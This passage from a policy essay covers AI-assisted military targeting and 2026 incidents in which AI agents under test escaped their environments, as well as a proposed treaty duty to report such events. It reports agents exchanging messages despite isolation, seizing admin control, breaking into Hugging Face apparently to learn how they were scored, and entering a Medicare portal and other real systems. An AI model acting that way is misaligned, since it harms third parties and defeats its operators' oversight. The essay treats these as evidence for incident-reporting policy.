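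An automatic launch system can frighten an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The convention could therefore forbid states from announcing such a system as well as from building one, and other governments would notice an announcement without inspecting anything. The ban on announcements would not cover a government that secretly automated its retaliation to reassure itself.

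## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Recent wars show how people use targeting software when a commander is waiting for targets or an enemy is jamming the equipment, pressures that were absent from the experiments. The evidence from these wars is patchier, however, because armies seldom release their records of what the software recommended and how long anyone spent checking it. Outsiders depend mostly on anonymous officers, manufacturers and leaks.

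### Gaza

The Israeli army acknowledges using software called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets in Gaza in a single day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. He said the army attacked half of those 100 targets.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on a second system, Lavender. Their report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, and the army disputes it. According to the officers, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people. Analysts checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90% of them correct, after which the army let officers act on the list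 without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They said another program alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, where aircraft often bombed him.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The 37,000 and 3,700 figures are not counts of strikes or deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The officers said that those wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. Checking the target's sex would not have caught most of these errors.

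The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of an army intelligence AI centre described software that finds unknown militants by their resemblance to known ones. The army also called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently. That may be the written rule, even if officers in a hurry ignored it.

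There is therefore fairly good evidence that a scoring system existed, but the error rate and the claim of 20-second checks come from a few anonymous witnesses. The New York Times later reported, from its own interviews, that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This is close to what +972's sources had said about strikes on junior militants and makes their account of permissive rules more credible, but it does not confirm how carefully anyone checked Lavender's output. The Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments were warier of software than of human analysts, but they were not working through a list of thousands of potential targets.

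Both systems are decision support, because a person approved each target before the attack. They would still be decision support if the person had spent only two seconds approving each target.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason to give drones more autonomy. Many attack drones there are cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by video, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres. With a feature called terminal guidance, the attack goes roughly as follows:

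1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target, and software on the drone locks on to it.
3. If the link fails, the software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it.

The pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack. Nobody will see a red cross on the truck, even if the drone gets close enough for its camera to show one.

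Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her figures come from people who build and use the drones. They measure only whether a drone reached what the pilot had marked, not how often the pilot marked the wrong thing.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and that Ukrainian forces had used it on a small scale to attack without a human operator. No independent investigator is known to have confirmed such an attack. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, has been widely used in Ukraine and "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation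 to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Its wide use is much better documented than its autonomy, because a video of the explosion doesn't show whether the drone or an operator chose the target.

A drone that has only terminal guidance is closer to an ordinary guided missile than to an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the individual target. A Scout that searches for tanks by itself is an autonomous weapon. The two may carry similar cameras and processors, so a software update alone could turn one into the other.

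### Iran

American forces used Claude in their operations against Iran hours after the Pentagon blacklisted its maker, Anthropic, on 27 February 2026, according to press reports summarised by Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the US military uses to combine intelligence and plan operations. Claude reportedly helped assess intelligence, plan strikes and explore how the fighting might develop. Hiebert adds that it was also reportedly key to the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

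These reports describe Claude advising officers, not controlling weapons. They omit details a commander would most need to check, such as whether Claude proposed particular targets, how often officers rejected its suggestions, and whether officers could see which parts of a plan came from it. "Planning strikes" could mean choosing a building to destroy or working out when tankers should refuel the bombers. The UN mission's finding on American war crimes in Iran does not by itself show what part software played.

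The evidence on Iran is weaker than the evidence on Gaza, where some of the people who approved targets have described their work. If the press reports are right, general-purpose language models have moved from wargames into the planning of a real war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, concludes that AI now automates or advises on steps before and after someone aims and fires a weapon, while American policy concentrates on the weapon.

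### What American policy requires

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 version as its first major update. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does.

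The directive defines autonomous weapons in much the usual way, but it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category would include the Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior review, as are certain defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

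The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask for new instructions. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Much depends on what counts as "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement varies with the situation. Tan finds a similar problem in "specific target group". He imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a semi-autonomous weapon does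 nearly everything an autonomous one does, without the review that autonomous weapons undergo.

The review is hard to assess from outside. Certain officials can waive it "in cases of urgent military need", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, and a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The Pentagon may have had no weapons of the kind the review was meant for, or its categories may have exempted them. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons they had reviewed. As Tan reads it, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. He knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed this. It is reportedly developing armed jet skis that could eventually become such weapons.

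President Donald Trump ordered another update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The same memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, so an update could loosen the directive as easily as clarify it. The Pentagon also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

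Congress may put some of the policy into law. In June a Senate committee approved rules requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop such systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test whether the systems work faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

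Other countries have looser or less detailed policies. Britain said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable, but it has largely left its armed forces to judge what each context requires.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A commercial dispute in early 2026 exposed the weakness of a policy that a government can rewrite. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Hiebert, Anthropic would object to autonomous weapons only until the models could ensure that such weapons did not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

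The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also argued that military policy or legislation already covered Anthropic's limits, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. That argument is only partly right for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires a review but doesn't prohibit the weapons, and the Pentagon can waive the review or change the directive. The Pentagon could not have changed a limit in a contract without Anthropic's agreement.

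The Pentagon has a better argument about control. A military that depends on a supplier's software during a war cannot easily accept that the supplier might switch it off over a disagreement about what the contract allows. Elected governments are also more accountable for decisions about war than company executives are. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries. In a filing, the government warned that the company could manipulate its models to undermine military systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

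Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. It won a first ruling in California on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In August a federal judge again ruled for Anthropic. A Pentagon official responded in September that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He could probably say this because the Washington case was separate. The Pentagon also announced that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

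Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change AI that American forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations says this provision is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic case.

One supplier's refusal had little effect on what the military could buy. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the blacklisting. Its national security chief argued that the deal keeps its models out of weapons because they run only on remote servers, and a weapon would need to run them on board. This would keep an OpenAI model out of a drone that has lost its link, but a model on a server could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone. The safeguard therefore depends on what the people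 between the model and the drone are required to do.

The reported use of Claude in Iran probably did not breach either of Anthropic's limits. By all accounts, the model was used for advisory work that both Anthropic and the US government accepted, even during their months-long dispute over fully autonomous weapons.

### Whether better targeting protects civilians

Protecting civilians depends on choosing the right target as well as hitting it. Governments that want AI in targeting usually cite precision first, and Trump's memorandum promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Terminal guidance helps a weapon hit what someone aimed it at, but it does not help that person choose the right target. If Lavender marked the wrong man, a more accurate bomb would have been more likely to kill him.

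AI could also improve identification, for example by noticing a playground that a tired analyst missed. People make serious mistakes without it, as the officers who ordered the attack on the World Central Kitchen convoy did. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has presumably improved since then, but no army has published newer figures from combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that tuning a model to one region can make it less reliable elsewhere.

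The evidence on speed is stronger. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American corps using Maven could match the targeting work of a 2003 Iraq War headquarters with about 20 people instead of 2,000. Faster planning can protect civilians if staff use the time saved to check who lives next to a target. Kochavi's figures suggest that an army may use that time to find more targets instead. If software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but the army carried out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians would die.

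Resistance to jamming is the most convincing military argument for autonomy in drones, because a pilot who has lost the signal cannot exercise any judgement. It is a good argument for terminal guidance, where the pilot has already chosen the target. It is weaker for drones that choose their own targets, since both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect and which keep the pilot in control throughout the flight. The cables limit range and can snag or break, so they don't suit every mission.

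Cost is another reason to use autonomous weapons. The new American command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap machines. One person can fly only one drone at a time but can supervise many autonomous ones, and no government wants to be the only one paying for a pilot per drone. China's armed forces have been commissioning prototypes that identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, according to research Hiebert cites.

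Humanitarian organisations have more direct evidence of harm, but they too lack a comparison with strikes planned without AI. The testimony from Gaza describes loose rules on civilian deaths as well as hurried use of software, and a commander willing to risk 20 civilians to kill a junior militant could have done the same with a handwritten list. The software probably contributed by making the list long enough for those rules to apply thousands of times. Nobody has published data on similar strikes planned with and without AI, the obvious way to test either side's claims.

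### What a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss

A treaty's definitions would determine which of these systems it covers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose covering any system that needs machine learning to function, carries the risks of machine learning, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. The table applies their definition and two existing ones to the systems used in the three wars.

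| System | Directive 3000.09 | CCW draft definition of December 2025 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender and the Gospel, as the officers described them | Not a weapon system | Not covered | Covered |
| Maven with Claude | Not a weapon system | Not covered | Covered when it advises on strikes |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Probably not covered, because the pilot selects the target | Covered if machine learning does the tracking |
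| Saker Scout searching by itself | Autonomous | Covered | Covered |

Only the Scout clearly counts as an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, and it has the weakest evidence of use. Lavender may have influenced thousands of strikes, but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to it. Such a treaty might encourage armies to keep a person in the process for legal reasons but give that person almost nothing to do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential definition that is narrower still, covering only systems able to expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations. That definition would exclude most weapons now in service.

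The simplest defence of the narrow approach is that a treaty must start somewhere. The wider test might also require an army to submit translation software for special oversight if analysts used it on intercepted calls before a strike. Governments that already resist rules for a small category of weapons would resist this far more strongly.

Drafters could avoid part of the problem by regulating the approval of a strike instead of the software behind it. They could require the army to have a second source of evidence and to record what the approving officer saw and for how long. The Senate committee's requirement to keep the data and logic behind each target is a step towards this. Such a record could settle the argument over the 20 seconds, but only for people the Israeli army allowed to read it.

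## AI systems acting outside control, and agreements to share warnings

The armies in those wars meant to use their software, but the convention's third part concerns rogue AI, which acts outside its operator's control. In 2026 several companies disclosed such cases. All involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. None involved a military network, but the cases are still useful evidence because the dates the companies published show how long an operator can take to learn what its own system has done.

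### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

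OpenAI gives most of the dates in its technical report:

- 27 June: An alert led staff to agents that were using an internal service in ways nobody intended. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and told its maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July.
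- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion by itself, announced it publicly.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- 19 July: Other agent activity, inside OpenAI's own network, set off an alert.
- 20 July: Staff following up that alert found Hugging Face credentials and got in touch again. The two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.
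- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned something else, and Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by then. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also said that OpenAI noticed only well after someone had alerted the FBI.

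OpenAI told the victim, Hugging Face, on the day it understood what had happened, nine days after the break-in began. A reporting deadline that started when the company recognised the incident would have changed nothing, but one with an earlier trigger might have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours that agents had taken over a system they were not supposed to control, a government office would have known by 8 July, three days before the break-in. The report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and an official reading a one-page report would probably have believed so too. But when Hugging Face went to the police, somebody could have compared the two reports and called OpenAI several days sooner.

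The outside investigators could not examine whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. Their agreement with the company covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how OpenAI had responded, and the company could redact anything non-public. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls in drafting. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

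### Incidents that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

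Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but had not identified it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted would probably have learned nothing otherwise, so a developer's duty to notify matters much more for them.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It disclosed the incident on 9 September and said it had notified everyone affected. It also retracted part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic says it was too quick to accept what the models wrote about their beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose promptly.

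A government that passed the July explanation to a foreign military would have given it wrong information in good faith. That is a good reason to limit a first notice to what happened and when, and to send an explanation of the causes later, marked as provisional.

A separate case shows that it may not be obvious which government should notify others. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Here a British government body was testing an American model. If such a system damaged something in a third country, the duty to notify should probably fall on whoever was running it, since they have the logs and can switch it off.

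### An email to the wrong inbox

An incident in Australia comes closest to what the convention would cover because the victim was a foreign government. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

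Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off inbox of the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the delay.

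Australia waited 83 days for the email, including 29 days after OpenAI wrote up the incident. A deadline could have cut most of those 29 days, and a named contact who was always on duty could have cut most of the nine days that followed. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the rest of the wait.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
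|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Australian portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Claude, first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

These are only the incidents that became public. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, but the company did not publicly confirm this until Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI had filed a report with European Union regulators by 7 September (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026).

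### Why American law did not require a report

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which has four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might have to finish its investigation before it knew whether it had to report, although the report is meant to start one. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether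 an event was unexpected, revealed a dangerous capability or exposed a security failure. They would accept a minimal notice at first and a fuller account later. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A report to California might also never leave the United States. The clause on sharing reports, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as recipients. Officials must consider trade secrets and national security before sharing a report. Arnold and Llerena want American authorities to share selected reports with close allies, and note that the EU's AI Act already allows such exchanges under confidentiality agreements. A convention would have to extend sharing to rivals, because a rival government may be the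 one that most needs a warning.

### Four earlier agreements

#### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone so that each side could write in its own language and the other could translate carefully. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither was required to send any.

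President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in the eastern Mediterranean. He told Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the scene only to investigate. After an AI incident, a government would similarly need to explain an alarming event before a rival misread it. But Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, and Soviet naval ships in the region could watch them.

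#### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The hotline gave the two governments a means of communication, and the 1971 agreement told them when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union undertook to notify each other immediately in three situations, of which the last two count only if they could create a risk of nuclear war:

1. An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create such a risk. The state that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless.
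2. Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects.
3. There are signs of interference with those warning systems or their communications.

They also agreed to give advance notice of planned missile launches beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

The third situation would already cover an AI agent that disrupted a Russian or American warning network. The state that sees the interference must notify the other, which is sensible because the other government may not know anything is wrong. China is not a party to the agreement.

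#### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range, and several collided. In 1972 the two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks and use a common set of signals. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

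The yearly meeting may be the most useful part for AI. Engineers from both sides could review the past year's incidents in private, learn how long the other side usually takes to trace one, and get to know the people who would answer in an emergency. The rules of conduct are harder to apply to AI because they depend on an officer on the bridge who can see the other ship and read its signals.

#### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

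When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow made its first announcement that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and more than 120 states have joined it. It is the most complete model for an AI duty:

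- Trigger: an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The duty covers private companies' facilities as well as the state's own.
- Content: the state reports the time, place and nature of the accident at once. It then supplies the known or presumed cause, the likely course of events, measurements and protective steps, and keeps updating them.
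- Recipients: it notifies the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency, directly or through the agency. Every party names a contact point that is available continuously.
- Questions: it must answer an affected country's requests for more information promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

The military exception applies to nuclear weapons but not to military reactors. The list of covered facilities includes any nuclear reactor "wherever located", so a submarine's reactor is covered. States may report weapons accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.

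The convention has no penalties, and a state can deny that it caused a release. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals using the measurements and wind patterns. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. In July 2026 Hugging Face was in the position of the Swedish plant, but it had no comparable way to find the source. An AI convention that copied the exemption for weapons would also fail to cover the incidents most likely to start a war.

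### The US-Chinese channel

Shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York at the time (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Jiang's idea of a hotline for AI incidents was similar.

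*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical statements in which both governments announced an agreement after the summit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI", and said the exchange would be "in November 2026". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the two texts seem to mean the same thing. However, most people use the term for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could claim that the agreement covers only those systems.

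Neither quoted passage defines an incident, names anyone to answer a call, sets a deadline, or specifies whether the channel covers military systems or private companies. A separate Chinese summary of the leaders' meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan calls the arrangement a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification.

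The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system disrupted a military network, officials might first have to decide which of the two lines to use.

It is unclear whether the November exchange settled any of these points. Trump and Xi issued a statement on military decisions that month, but a duty officer would still need to know whom to call.

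### Half an hour to explain an accident

Suppose an American company's AI agent, looking for spare computing power, strays into a Chinese military network and cuts the data links to several coastal radars. The US Navy happens to be exercising nearby.

- 02:00: Radar screens at a coastal headquarters go blank.
- 02:05: Technicians trace the traffic to servers in the United States. Blinding radars is a natural first move in an attack, and the commander asks permission to disperse missile launchers.
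- 02:10: Beijing calls Washington. The American duty officer has never heard of the agent, and neither has anyone in the US government.
- 02:30: Beijing has to decide about the launchers.

China would first have to share the addresses of the servers and the time the trouble began, because Washington could not find the company without them. From these details, Washington would also learn which Chinese system had failed and how quickly China had noticed.

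The United States would then need to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack, which company was responsible, when the agent had been shut down and whether other copies were running. It could also say what its ships were doing and when it would send its next message. It would not need to share the model, its code or details of the flaw the agent had used.

Beijing might still not believe any of it, because an attacker would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that it was an attack. The next table gives invented figures for how often each response would follow an accident and an attack, and the chance of an attack that officials would see after each response.

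| By 02:30, Beijing has received | After an accident | After an attack | Remaining suspicion of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verbal assurance | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| A shutdown it can confirm on its own network | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| No confirmed shutdown | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The assurance alone is almost no evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would give it almost as readily as an innocent one. The shutdown is much more convincing because an attacker would have to give up the advantage it had just gained. American ships turning away from the coast would help for the same reason.

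The last row is troubling because, once a channel exists, Beijing may expect proof and treat its absence as a sign of guilt, when the real reason could be that nobody in Washington has found the company yet. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to Hugging Face, even though the two companies were not hostile to each other. If an innocent government could arrange a confirmed shutdown in time in only 5% of cases, and an attacker would do so in 1%, the lack of one would leave Beijing's suspicion at about 21%, almost where it began. Joint drills and yearly reviews could therefore help both sides by showing them in advance how slow tracing usually is.

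### Designing the duty

A workable duty could combine parts of the four agreements with the lessons of 2026:

- **Trigger.** An AI system has entered or disrupted a foreign network without permission, or has escaped its operator's controls and could do so. Nobody has to prove harm, deception or intent first.
- **Deadlines.** The operator tells its own government within 24 hours of suspecting this. The government warns the affected state immediately if a military or nuclear system is involved, and otherwise within 72 hours.
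- **Recipient.** Each state names an office that is staffed day and night and can reach the leadership.
- **Content.** The first notice gives the time, the systems affected, technical identifiers and the steps taken. Causes follow later.
- **Questions.** A state that sees trouble can ask whether another state's AI is responsible. The other must reply, even if only to say that it is still looking.

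Under these terms, Australia would have heard from Washington by 16 August, rather than from OpenAI on 10 September. For Hugging Face, the trigger would have applied by 5 July.

A low threshold for sending warnings could produce too many of them. METR had already documented dozens of other cases of AI agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. If each set off a call between governments, officers would soon stop paying attention. METR proposes that companies systematically log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Governments could exchange summaries of the minor cases once a year and keep the emergency line for cases that might look like an attack.

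### Why governments and companies might stay silent

**Secrecy** is the hardest obstacle when the escaped system is a military one. A government that admits its cyber agent has strayed into a rival's network also reveals that it has such an agent, and perhaps what the agent was looking for. Supporters of a duty to warn can reply that the rival already has traces of the intrusion in its own logs, so the admission may reveal less than it seems to. They can also point to the 1971 agreement, in which both sides agreed to report interference with missile warning systems, a highly sensitive military subject. The argument about logs is weaker if the rival hasn't noticed the intrusion, because many governments would probably keep quiet about something that might otherwise never come to light.

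Companies, by contrast, worry that a report will become evidence against them. California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports in some cases. American aviation offers a stronger incentive to report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could bar courts from using the notice itself as proof of fault, while still letting victims sue over the damage. The protection should end if the company misses the reporting deadline.

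A rival can also learn from a warning which defences fail. OpenAI's handling of a software flaw in 2026 is fairly reassuring, because it told the software's maker privately and described the flaw to the public only later. An emergency notice can leave out the method, because the receiving state mainly needs to know what to block and whether the danger is over.

The record of calls between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone for hours. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These were probably political decisions rather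 than technical failures. Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position, and some Chinese analysts argue that reliable hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China.

A treaty cannot make a minister answer the phone, but it could route the first call to a duty officer authorized to exchange technical facts, so that answering would not commit the leadership to anything. Regular test messages would show in peacetime whether anyone was answering; operators on the Moscow line have sent them every hour. In the radar example, Beijing places the call because it needs to know whether it is under attack. It therefore has a better reason to use the line than it had in 2001 or 2023, when the Americans were calling about incidents that Chinese officials blamed on them.

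## Whether compliance could be checked

A caller would know if a government ignored an emergency call, but a state could break the convention's other rules without changing anything a satellite can photograph, by connecting software to its missiles or letting its drones choose their own targets. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought verification was effective if it exposed any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) adopts this as a goal but adds that methods that fall short can still help by leaving a state unsure whether it could cheat undetected.

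### Why missiles are easier

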